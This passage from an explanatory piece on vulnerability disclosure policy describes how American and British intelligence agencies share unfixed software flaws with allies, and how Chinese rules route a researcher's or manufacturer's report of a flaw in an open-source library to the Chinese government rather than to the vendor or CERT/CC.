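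Intelligence services have separate arrangements for sharing unfixed flaws. The American charter allows the government to tell allies about a flaw it is keeping from the vendor. Britain's equities process, which its signals intelligence agency GCHQ described publicly in 2018, exempts flaws that a partner has already reviewed and shared. One ally's decision to keep a flaw secret can therefore apply to both countries, although the second country's hospitals may depend on the software much more than the first's.

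These countries have no similar arrangement with China, whose rules also block the ordinary route. A researcher in Shanghai who finds the missing length check is allowed to tell the American volunteer, but not Gold Eagle or CERT/CC. If a Chinese manufacturer uses the library in its own products, it is supposed to report the flaw to the Chinese government within 48 hours of learning about it. The U.S. government will learn of the flaw before publication only if the volunteer, or someone else who knows, decides to pass it on.
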